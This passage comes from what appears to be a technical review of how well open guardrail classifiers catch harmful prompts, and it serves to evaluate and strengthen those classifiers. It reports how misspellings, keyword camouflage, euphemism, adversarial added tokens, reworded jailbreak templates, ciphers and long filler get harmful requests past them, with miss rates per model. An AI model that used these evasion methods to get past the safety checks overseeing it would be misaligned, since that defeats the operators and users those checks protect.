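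The toxicity score also averages over the snippet and the text that originally followed it. The paper reports tests on prompts only, so text that the classifiers never received may have determined some of the labels.

A classifier's policy, the list of harms it is meant to flag, explains much of the rest. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the 103 items from HarmBench and 93% of the 154 from StrongREJECT, two sets of plainly harmful requests, but only 22% of the toxic web text. It missed profanity more often than any other category (88% of the time), probably because Llama Guard's list of harms doesn't include swearing. Harsh and colleagues suspect that it relies on keywords and so misses implicit harm, but that wouldn't explain the missed profanity, since swear words are easy to find by keyword.

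Averaged over all 14 models, recall was highest for suicide and self-harm (78%) and violence (71%), and lowest for profanity (51%) and threats (43%). The best model caught 73% of threats, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 11%. Most of the threats come from the web snippets, so the low recall on threats may reflect how Perspective defines a threat more than how classifiers handle a user who threatens someone.

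Qwen3Guard caught every HarmBench item but only 55% of the StrongREJECT items, while the four models ranked just below it caught all the StrongREJECT items. The paper suggests a bias specific to the dataset, but an error in the set-up could also explain the gap.

### Two other comparisons

Artificial Analysis's June 2026 comparison used 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. ToxicChat supplies 70% of the prompts, but the three datasets count equally in the average, so an XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as a ToxicChat prompt.

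Artificial Analysis wrote the policies for models that normally take one from the operator, and the wording differed between models. The criteria for Granite Guardian list jailbreak attempts as unsafe, while the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't mention them. The two models could therefore both follow their instructions correctly and still disagree about a harmless question inside a jailbreak prompt. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guardrail is best. For high-stakes products, such as clinical tools, it recommends considering recall on the harms in that field before overall F1.

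The GuardBench leaderboard covers more data and more languages. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best Granite Guardian model averages an F1 of about 86, and the lowest-ranked model on the leaderboard, Llama Guard 3 1B, averages about 71. IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English data, yet its best model loses only about five points in German, French, Italian and Spanish. MD-Judge, an academic model, falls from 86 on English prompts to 66–72 in the other four languages.

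Small differences on any of these leaderboards deserve little attention, because how a team runs a model can affect its score more than the choice of model. ShieldGemma 2B has an F1 of 77 on GuardBench's English prompts, but it averages 10 over five other prompt sets in the comparison by Sai and colleagues, which means it flagged almost nothing. Scores also depend on the dataset. In the same comparison, Llama Guard 3 scores 99 on HarmBench and 53 on ToxicChat.

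WildGuardTest contains disguised prompts, so Artificial Analysis' average reflects them to some extent. But none of the three comparisons tests whether a classifier still catches a request after it has been rewritten.

### The same hundred requests, rewritten

In a November 2025 study, Bassani and Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared how 15 models scored on standard and rewritten prompts. Thirteen are guardrail classifiers, and the other two are the general-purpose model Mistral 7B with two different sets of instructions. The 100 unsafe prompts come from SimpleSafetyTests and are all blatantly harmful. The researchers also applied most of the same alterations to a control set of 100 safe prompts.

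The table shows miss rates on the unsafe prompts for six of the models. Each prompt has five versions with typing errors and six with camouflaged keywords. For each of these two types of rewriting, a prompt counts as missed if the classifier labels any of the versions safe.

| Classifier | Plain | Typing errors | Camouflage | Indirect wording | One added token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 54% |
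| Llama Guard 2 8B | 8% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 97% |
| MD-Judge 7B | 3% | 47% | 64% | 39% | 78% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% | 61% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 13% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 41% |

Scores on plain prompts are a poor guide to scores on rewritten ones. MD-Judge misses 3% of the plain prompts and ShieldGemma 9B misses 28%, but when the prompts contain typing errors, the two miss nearly the same share.

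Llama Guard 3 8B matters most in practice because it accounted for 56% of all guardrail downloads from Hugging Face in February 2025. It missed 1% of the requests when they used explicit terms, but about a third when the researchers replaced those terms with hints and euphemisms. Rewriting requests this way takes no special skill or software.

Fine-tuning a model for safety didn't reliably help. Bassani and Sanchez compared MD-Judge, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, with an ordinary Mistral 7B given the same instructions. The ordinary model missed 36% of the prompts with typing errors, while MD-Judge missed 47%. With one added token, they missed 15% and 78% respectively. MD-Judge did much better on jailbreak framings, which its developers had included in its training.

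### Typing errors tend to fool a classifier on the same prompts

The five kinds of typing error are a deleted letter, an inserted letter, a wrong letter, two swapped letters and a mixture of these. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 11%, 6%, 13%, 9% and 8% of the prompts respectively. If these misses were independent, the share of prompts with at least one miss would be:

1 − (0.89 × 0.94 × 0.87 × 0.91 × 0.92) = 39%

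The actual share was 20%. If the misses had overlapped completely, it would have equaled the highest of the five rates, 13%. The next table compares these figures for four of the models.

| Classifier | Complete overlap | Observed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 13% | 20% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 33% | 50% | 78% |
| MD-Judge 7B | 34% | 47% | 76% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 43% | 48% | 92% |

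In every row, the observed figure is closer to the value expected under complete overlap than to the value expected under independence. The overlap is most extreme for ShieldGemma, which already misses 28 of the prompts when they are spelled correctly. After one kind of typing error, the other four add very few misses. Its developers would gain more by working on the subjects it misses than by training it on misspellings.

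The six kinds of camouflage succeed on the same prompts less often than the kinds of typing error do. Against Llama Guard 3 8B, the most effective kind alone succeeds on 22% of prompts, and at least one of the six succeeds on 32%. The second figure would be 44% if the kinds succeeded independently of one another. An attacker therefore gains more by switching to a different kind of camouflage than by switching to a different kind of typing error.

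None of these figures is an upper limit, because Bassani and Sanchez made only one random version of each prompt for each kind of rewrite, and an attacker could make hundreds.

Even a low average miss rate gives little protection against an attacker who can make many attempts. When researchers put 100 requests inside 84 published jailbreak framings, Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting prompts, but it missed every request in at least one framing. The same was true of Llama Guard 3 1B, which missed only 5% on average. The published averages don't show whether different framings work for different requests or a few framings work for nearly all of them. The second case would be much easier to fix.

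### What the harmless prompts reveal about Granite Guardian

Granite Guardian has by far the lowest miss rates in the study, partly because it tends to flag odd spelling. This table compares the 3.1 8B version with Llama Guard 3 8B.

| Alteration | Granite Guardian: unsafe missed | Granite Guardian: safe flagged | Llama Guard: unsafe missed | Llama Guard: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
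| Wrong letters | 1% | 27% | 13% | 2% |
| Vowels removed | 0% | 49% | 22% | 2% |
| Characters replaced | 0% | 92% | 10% | 21% |
| Letters spaced out | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Granite Guardian flags nearly every prompt with replaced characters, so its verdicts on them are almost no help in telling harmful prompts from safe ones. In the last row, however, where the researchers put spaces between the letters, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed one harmful prompt in 100 and raised no false alarms, so it must have recognised the words. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that these models learned to treat camouflage as unsafe whatever the content, which fits some rows but is too harsh for the last one.

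When prompts contain typing errors, the choice between the two models depends on the product. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flags between 10% and 27% of harmless prompts that have one misspelling per keyword. That rate would be too high for a customer service chatbot, but a service that handles dangerous material and has human reviewers might accept it.

Ciphers are the clearest example of a classifier responding only to a prompt's form. Granite Guardian 3 8B passed all 200 prompts, harmful and harmless, in one encoding and flagged all 200 in another. Its miss rate was 100% in the first encoding and 0% in the second, although it did not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in either. Twelve of the 15 models passed every harmful prompt in at least one of the three encodings, and the other three often flagged harmless text in the same encodings.

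MD-Judge caught all 8,400 harmful prompts placed in jailbreak framings, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless prompts placed in the same framings. Granite Guardian 3 2B missed almost none of the harmful prompts and flagged only 22% of the harmless ones. Some of the flags on harmless prompts may be correct, because some framings may be unsafe in themselves.

The study has no harmless controls for indirect wording. Granite Guardian's low miss rates on indirectly worded prompts (3% to 9%) can't come from flagging odd spelling, because these prompts use ordinary English. They may reflect real understanding, as Bassani and Sanchez suggest when they credit better training. Testing harmless prompts full of hints and euphemisms would help show whether the model flags indirect wording even when it is harmless.

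### A known attack in new words

One of the published attacks in the study wraps a request in layers of fiction. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged all 100 harmful prompts and all 100 harmless prompts in every version of the original template, which suggests that it was detecting the template. To check, Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic. The model then missed up to 98% of the harmful prompts, depending on the fictional setting.

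The other Granite Guardian models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. If a prompt counts as missed when it got through in any setting, the miss rate rose from 2% to 52% for the 3.1 8B version and from 0% to 29% for the 3 8B version. The researchers infer that the models had probably seen this attack, or a very similar one, in training.

Part of the increase must have another cause, because miss rates also rose for models that showed no sign of having memorised the template. Llama Guard 3 8B's rate rose from 15% to 68%, and Llama Guard 3 1B's from 62% to 100%. The new wording seems to make harmful prompts harder to detect in general. Llama Guard 2 is the exception, as its miss rate fell from 90% to 81%.

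This weakens the evidence for Bassani and Sanchez's suspicion that ShieldGemma was also trained on the attack. ShieldGemma 9B missed 33% of the harmful prompts in the original template and 80% in the new one. But it flagged none of the harmless prompts in the original, whereas a model that had learned to associate the template with harm would flag harmless prompts too. Its miss rate also rose by about as much as Llama Guard 3 8B's. By contrast, Granite Guardian 3 2B's perfect score on harmful prompts, its false alarms on harmless ones and its near-total failure after rewording all point to memorisation.

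### One added token

The last alteration adds text found by automated search. Bassani and Sanchez report that adding a single token raised the average miss rate of the 15 models from about 7% on the plain prompts to 44.5%. Rates for individual models ranged from 8% for Granite Guardian 3.1 2B to 97% for Llama Guard 2. With four tokens, the miss rate was between 81% and 100% for every model, including the Granite Guardian models, whose developers had trained them on text found by the same method.

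The search needs a copy of the classifier, so attackers can run it on the models in this study, which anyone can download, but not on a classifier that a company keeps private. Even if a prompt gets past the classifier, the main model may refuse it. Researchers have used 20-token additions to get past the safety training of chat models, and Bassani and Sanchez think one addition could plausibly defeat both a classifier and the model behind it, though they didn't test this.

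### Are newer classifiers better?

The study covers models available in early 2025, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and leaves out commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation tool. All the prompts are in English. With 100 prompts, differences of a few points between models could easily be due to chance. The prompts are plainly harmful, so miss rates would probably be higher for subtler requests.

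Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and newer versions of Granite Guardian have come out since, but outsiders can't run them on the same test because the altered prompts are private. On GuardSet-X, a 5B version of Granite Guardian missed most of the unsafe items once they contained misleading text.

False alarms allow a more direct comparison of older and newer classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* measured them with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injection attacks. Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%, while the older Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.9%.

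Each group has only 113 prompts, so Llama Guard 4's increase is three prompts and Qwen3Guard's is four. Only Granite Guardian's increase, from two prompts to twelve, is big enough to take seriously. ShieldGemma and the paper's own model flagged nothing, but this is little to ShieldGemma's credit because it passes so much harmful content elsewhere.

### Training a classifier to ignore the wording

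Developers can add disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, to the training data, as WildGuard's developers did. *DARWIN* reports that a classifier trained on both kinds reached an average recall of 95.0% on nine safety benchmarks and let through nearly all ordinary harmless prompts.

*Guarding the Meaning*, from Qualcomm, works with chatbot responses instead of user prompts and needs no human labels. The researchers generate several paraphrases of each response and have the classifier score them all. They then fine-tune the classifier to move every score in the group towards a single target.

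The choice of target affects accuracy. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful response get safety scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.90, where 1 means safe. The mean is 0.31, so training towards it would raise the scores of the three versions that the classifier had most confidently judged harmful. In the experiments, using the mean often gave the fewest changes of verdict, but accuracy fell because the models drifted towards calling everything safe. The researchers therefore use a lower target, about 0.10 in this example, when a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest.

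The measure of success is the label flip rate, the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the classifier's verdict. The rate is calculated separately for responses that the classifier first rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous or clearly safe, and the three rates are then averaged.

| Classifier | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
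| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Llama Guard and Granite Guardian make a worthwhile gain in consistency without losing accuracy. ShieldGemma 2B's consistency improves the most, but it is still wrong about half the time, and it now makes the same mistake however the response is worded.

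The gains carry over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict on 37% of clearly unsafe responses, down from 58%. But three of the six models, including this one, changed their verdicts on clearly safe responses more often than before. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B's rate rose from 19% to 27%, which would mean more false alarms for users with an unusual style.

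Some of the flips may also be correct, because the small language model that checked the paraphrases was not very reliable. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the researchers' threshold, although accepting only its most confident answers raises that share. One of the paper's examples paraphrases a statement that people must return to their national jurisdictions as a demand that they go back to their own country. Llama Guard rated the second version as far less safe, and many people would agree with that rating.

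The paper also reports that temperature scaling, a calibration method that rescales a classifier's confidence, cut ShieldGemma's flip rate on ambiguous responses from 50% to 3%. This can't be a real improvement, because temperature scaling leaves every verdict at the 0.5 threshold unchanged, so the same paraphrases still flip. It only changes which responses count as ambiguous.

None of this training targeted deliberate attacks, as the researchers say. Sangfor, the security company in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, instead retrained its classifier as attacks appeared in real traffic. It had trained the original model on about 200,000 records in two languages, most of which its security staff wrote to match clients' requirements. Sangfor then trained six new versions, each adding one of six threats that monitoring had found.

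## Scores on prompts the classifier has not met before

A public test set gets easier over time, even if classifiers don't get better at recognising harm. Its prompts end up in training data, sometimes by accident and sometimes because developers merge every public dataset they can find. Developers also use the scores to choose which version of a classifier to release, so the released version is slightly better suited to that test than to other prompts. Later datasets borrow from earlier ones, so any classifier trained on them also learns the test's way of phrasing harmful requests.

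Accidental copying of test questions into training data is common and hard to detect. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on general-purpose models, describes a search of the models' later-stage training data for questions from 30 benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations that simple text matching misses. The search found material related to 1,808 questions, or 6% of the total, in 20,671 training samples, which made up only about 0.09% of the data.

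### Three causes of a lower score

A classifier may do worse on new prompts because it trained on the old test items or close copies of them (contamination). It may also have overfitted to the way one dataset phrases harmful requests. Or the new prompts may cover subjects that were missing from its training, as with the gambling requests that Sangfor's classifier missed. A separate test can isolate each cause.

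| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Write new prompts on the same subjects in the same style | The classifier misses more of the new prompts |
| Overfitting to a style | Rewrite the same requests in an unfamiliar style | It misses more of the rewritten versions |
| Change of subject | Write plain prompts about harms absent from its training | It misses them despite the plain wording |

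Most new test sets change all three things at once. The new prompts may also be harder for any reader to judge, so a lower score alone doesn't show the cause.

Developers who have the training data can check for contamination directly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that 21.3% of the prompts in one of its tests, NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, overlapped with its training data, even after an attempt to remove such prompts. But the overlap hardly affected the score. Removing the 199 exact matches changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and a much stricter filter that removed a fifth of the prompts lowered it to 0.809.

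The audit could not detect translated copies. In the team's test set of Russian prompt injection attacks, 27.1% overlapped with the training data, compared with 0.07% in the English version of the same attacks. The classifier caught 99.9% of the attacks in Russian and 88% in English. Something besides memorisation of this team's training data must make the Russian version easier, because the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an even wider gap, catching 89% in Russian and 73% in English.

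### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

To measure how much classifiers depend on familiar datasets, Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) merged 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained linear probes on a model's internal activations. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. With three other models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 points.

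A second classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could reach the right verdict by recognising the dataset. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Leaving out a dataset can remove a type of attack as well as a style, and Fomin does not claim to have separated the two effects. Removing 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets barely changed the AUC.

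Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers from six families by adding refusal sentences to harmful responses, which isolates the effect of one stylistic feature. They traced the classifiers' reliance on this feature to a small set of components inside the models. Suppressing those components also improved results on a dataset they had not used to find them. These results are stronger evidence of overfitting to a style than a low score on a new dataset, because only the wording of the responses changed.

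### Ten classifiers on 145 new prompts

The most striking drop on new prompts comes from a November 2025 study by Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young ran ten open guardrail classifiers on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets. The other 145 were new, and many of them presented a request as academic research or a corporate security check.

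Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8% and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B at 81.0%. A community version of the original Llama Guard came last with 38.0%. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young concludes that benchmark scores may be misleading because of contamination, and that guardrails should be judged mainly by how well they generalise.

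The two accuracies aren't comparable, because the public set has 500 harmless prompts out of 1,300 (38%) and the new set has 10 out of 145 (7%). A classifier that labeled every prompt harmless would score 38% on the first and 7% on the second, a 31-point drop with no change in its behavior.

### Counting only the harmful prompts

Comparing the share of harmful prompts each classifier caught is fairer, and the published figures give that share within a narrow range. There are 935 harmful prompts, 800 public and 135 new. (One table in the paper lists 100 more harmless prompts than its total allows, but the accuracies match the total.) The paper doesn't report how many of the ten new harmless prompts each classifier got right, so the range covers every possibility from none to all ten.

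| Step | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on new prompts | 24.8% × 145 = 36 | 33.8% × 145 = 49 |
| New harmful prompts caught, after subtracting 0 to 10 | 26 to 36 of 135 (19–27%) | 39 to 49 of 135 (29–36%) |
| All harmful prompts caught | 21.8% × 935 = 204 | 82.0% × 935 = 767 |
| Public harmful prompts caught, by subtraction | 168 to 178 of 800 (21–22%) | 718 to 728 of 800 (90–91%) |

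Llama Guard's accuracy fell 26 points mainly because the new set has so few harmless prompts for it to correctly allow. It catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, so the drop nearly disappears after adjusting for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is still 53 to 62 points after this adjustment, which can be made for all nine classifiers whose accuracy the paper reports separately for each set.

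| Classifier | Reported drop in accuracy | Public harmful caught | New harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 46 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 41 points | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 39 points | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 38 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 points | 32–34% | 24–32% |
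| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 10 points | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 7 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The first five classifiers do much worse on the new prompts. The other four drop by at most 12 points. With only 135 new harmful prompts, differences below about 9 points could be due to chance.

Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be better choices where operators expect new attacks, because their scores dropped least. That's poor advice, because a small drop doesn't help an operator if the classifier was already doing badly. Both models wrongly flagged more than a third of harmless prompts, while Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught about as many of the new harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only 12% of the harmless ones.

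### Were the new prompts really attacks?

Several of the new "attacks" printed in the paper read like ordinary questions. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix. In another, a customer whose grandmother has died asks for a refund after the deadline. One of the corporate prompts asks how a company detects gradual damage to its machinery. A classifier that allows these prompts may be following its policy correctly, even though the study's annotators agreed closely with one another.

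The 28 corporate prompts had the highest error rate, 96.8% across all the models. Llama Guard 3 1B did best but flagged only 25% of them, a smaller share than the 36% of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged. The classifiers seem to have detected almost nothing suspicious in the corporate prompts, and some of those prompts may be harmless.

Wrong labels could explain Qwen3Guard's whole drop only if at least 60% of the supposed attacks were harmless under its policy. If it really catches 90% of harmful prompts, and every new prompt it flagged was harmful, then its 39 to 49 catches imply only 43 to 54 harmful prompts among the 135. Judging by the printed examples, that is possible, but wrong labels more likely explain only part of the drop.

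The choice of prompts also makes a large drop more likely. Young's team wrote the new prompts and acknowledges that it may have favoured styles it expected to succeed. The 800 public harmful prompts have limited variety. About 700 come from two jailbreak collections, and according to *AprielGuard*, the second took its jailbreaks from the first. Qwen3Guard's 90% therefore mostly measures how well it recognises one well-known style of jailbreak.

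Qwen3Guard 8B's score also varies widely between public datasets. In *AprielGuard*'s tests, its strict mode caught 85% of the prompts in the first of those collections but 56% in another set of disguised requests. Both sets were public, so publication can't explain the difference. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination, and that unfamiliar styles or differences in ability could also explain the drop. To separate these explanations, someone would need to rewrite the public requests in the style of the new ones and run the same classifiers on both versions.

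Another weakness of the study is that it counted an output as an error if its software couldn't find a verdict in it. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught 49.9% of harmful prompts, judged 12.5% safe, and gave no readable verdict on the other 37.6%. It caught 80% of the harmful prompts on which it gave a readable verdict, close to the 79% recall that *AprielGuard* reports for the same model on the first jailbreak collection. Granite Guardian, the study's best model at generalising, may therefore be a fairly good classifier whose answers the software often couldn't read.

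Across all the models, unreadable outputs added about 10 points to the error rate on the corporate prompts and 11 points on the public jailbreaks. They affected old and new prompts about equally, so they don't explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

### Classifiers that answer the request

Two of the ten classifiers sometimes answered a prompt when they should have classified it. By Young's count, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard did this in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. When asked for a sample fake news article for a journalism class, Granite Guardian began writing one about coffee making people immortal. Nemotron responded as a customer service agent and offered to process a return.

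This can happen because these classifiers are chat models that developers have fine-tuned to give verdicts, and some prompts seem to make them respond as chat models again. The team counted these cases by searching automatically for long, conversational outputs, and checked only a sample by hand. The test set-up may be partly responsible, since the same Granite Guardian model caught 99% of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and every prompt in HarmBench when *AprielGuard*'s developers ran it.

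Young calls the failure worse than an ordinary miss because the classifier produces harmful content. In most products, though, users never see a classifier's output, and the study limited outputs to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The bigger risk is software that treats a missing verdict as "safe", because a prompt that triggers the failure would then reach the main model.

Developers can prevent this by reading only the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*'s classifier works this way, so it always returns the more likely verdict and never an article, though the verdict can still be wrong.

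### Other languages

Some of the evidence often cited about guardrails in other languages comes from tests of whether a chat model refuses, with no separate classifier involved. For example, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested 61 configurations of chat models on harmful prompts in ten languages, and 22 were most vulnerable in English. Configurations of xAI's Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A check on whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages changed its rates by less than one percentage point. These results count against the common assumption that safety training is always weakest in less widely used languages, but they don't measure how well a classifier will work in Bengali.

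Direct tests of classifiers give mixed results. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compares five of them on harmful prompts in English and Russian from the Aya red-teaming dataset.

| Classifier | Caught in English | Caught in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 90.9% | 73.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.3% | 69.6% |

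WildGuard is the only classifier tested that does worse in Russian, losing 17 points. Qwen3Guard, which supports up to 119 languages, does slightly better in Russian despite being less than a tenth of WildGuard's size. Training data in the right language probably matters more here than model size. These figures come from harmful prompts only, so some of the high catch rates in Russian may come with extra false alarms.

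*AprielGuard* machine-translated its English benchmarks into eight languages and found little loss in performance except in Japanese. The paper tested only its own model this way. Machine translation keeps the subjects and structure of the English prompts, so the test may miss slang and local references people use when writing in their own language.

### Long inputs and conversations

There is less evidence on long inputs. *AprielGuard* tests its classifier on 282 items of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, built by inserting harmful material into long documents and conversations. The classifier caught 96% of the unsafe items and raised false alarms on 1% of the safe ones, but it caught only 78% of the unsafe items when it wrote out its reasoning first. The paper reports no other classifier's results on this test, and the same team built both the test and the model, so the result may not generalize.

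*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a single informal trial in which its classifier labelled a harmful request safe after the developers surrounded it with about 80,000 tokens of filler. They had trained the classifier on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and checked only that it would run on inputs of up to about 41,000. An operator should find out the longest input on which a developer has measured accuracy, because it may be far shorter than the longest input the software accepts.

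Conversations that turn harmful over several messages pose a different problem from long documents. OpenAI has a test with many such conversations, but it measures whether gpt-oss-safeguard gives unsafe answers when used as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against. For non-violent illicit requests, the 120B model gave acceptable answers to 99.1% of items in an older, simpler test and 67.4% in the newer one. The gap is a good reason to test classifiers on realistic conversations, but it doesn't measure how well this model classifies them.

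### Agent tasks

Classifiers built for chat transfer badly to AI agents, which use tools to send messages, change files or make payments. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran chat classifiers on five sets of agent actions. The first three in the table contain complete records of a task, and in the other two the classifier judges a single step.

| Test set | Qwen3Guard 8B, F1 | Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 |
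|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| R-Judge | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| ASSE Security | 34.2 | 20.3 |
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 0.0 | 26.1 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 77.3 | 82.3 |

Both classifiers do well only on the last set, probably because the user's request there is itself harmful and so resembles what they learned from chats. In the other sets, the harm often lies in an action, such as an agent following instructions hidden in a file. Chat classifiers have learned a policy about harmful content, so they can miss an action like an unauthorised payment, which may involve no harmful content. A general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters and no guardrail training averaged 63.3 on the first three sets, compared with 19.1 for Qwen3Guard, so the low scores can't be simply because the tasks are too hard for small models.

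*AprielGuard* reports a similar result on a different set of agent tasks. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94% of unsafe items on public safety benchmarks but only 25% in the agent tasks. Its false alarm rate fell from 18% to 2%, so a lower threshold might recover some of the misses. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught 86% of the unsafe tasks but also flagged 83% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

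Both comparisons come from teams presenting their own agent classifier, and *AprielGuard*'s developers also wrote the test. Still, two teams with different test sets found the same failure in the same models, so operators shouldn't assume that a good chat classifier will protect an agent.

### Keeping a test unfamiliar

The simplest remedy is to set prompts aside before development begins and use them only once. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a test of this kind on 156 Russian dialogues. The classifier wrongly flagged 56.3% of the safe replies in this reserved set, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% in two sets the developers had consulted during development. The safe replies in the reserved set continue role-play from jailbreak attempts, so the higher rate is probably due more to their unfamiliar style than to the developers' tuning. The developers would not have known about the problem without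 the reserved set, and they reported the result without changing the model.

A held-out set needs enough harmless prompts to measure false alarms separately, and ten are too few. It should also include some new prompts in the style of the public ones. If the classifier does well on those and badly on the rest of the set, contamination is an unlikely explanation. To keep the set private, builders must control where it goes. Sending it to a hosted classifier gives the developer a copy, so builders need an agreement that the developer won't keep the prompts or train on them.

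Filtering test items out of the training data helps too, but strict filters remove useful examples. An early rule in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* would have removed at least 92% of the candidate training data. A later version still removed too many harmless prompts that resembled harmful test items. A classifier needs those examples to avoid false alarms.

Dating the prompts also helps guard against contamination. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Contamination can't explain the rise, because the later prompts were not in the training data. A dated set can be used the same way to test any classifier with a known training cut-off, although a jailbreak posted in December may be a light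 edit of one from March.

Retraining every week on the detector's own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the average miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because most of the jailbreaks changed gradually. Retraining this way fails on a completely new kind of attack, since the detector labels the attack safe and then trains on its own mistake. To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues separate the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, attach it to other requests known to be harmful, and check whether the main model answers them. This method missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the retrained detector missed.

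Test sets also need to be replaced regularly. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results on its older set of disallowed requests because its recent models scored close to 100% on it. A new set makes scores from different years hard to compare, since a lower score may only mean that the prompts are harder. Running last year's classifier on this year's prompts solves that problem, and the old classifier is easy to keep.

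## Testing against attackers who adapt

A test on a fixed dataset runs each prompt once, and the verdict on one prompt doesn't affect the next. Real attackers keep trying after a block and may need only one success. Worst-case scoring accounts for this, but only for variants that someone wrote in advance. A fixed dataset can therefore prove that a classifier has a weakness, but a classifier that catches every attack in the dataset may still miss others.

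To learn how hard a system is to break, testers need attackers who see its responses and adjust to them. This is called adaptive testing, and the attackers can be programs or people.

| Test | What the attacker knows | Attempts | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Nothing about this system's responses | One per prompt | Little computing time once the dataset exists | Miss rate |
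| Automated search | A score, verdict or reply after each try | Up to a set limit, often hundreds per request | Computing time | Share of requests that get through within the limit |
| Paid red-teaming by selected people | Replies and blocks, often the system's design too | Hundreds of thousands in a large campaign | Tens of thousands of dollars in prizes, plus staff | Hours or queries per success, and its breadth |
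| Public bounty | Replies and blocks, sometimes a grader's feedback | Hundreds of thousands in a week | Similar | The same, plus how many people succeeded |

### Hours, queries and breadth

A miss rate isn't much use when attackers choose their own attempts, because it depends on how many ineffective attacks they try first. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The first jailbreak used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new attack.

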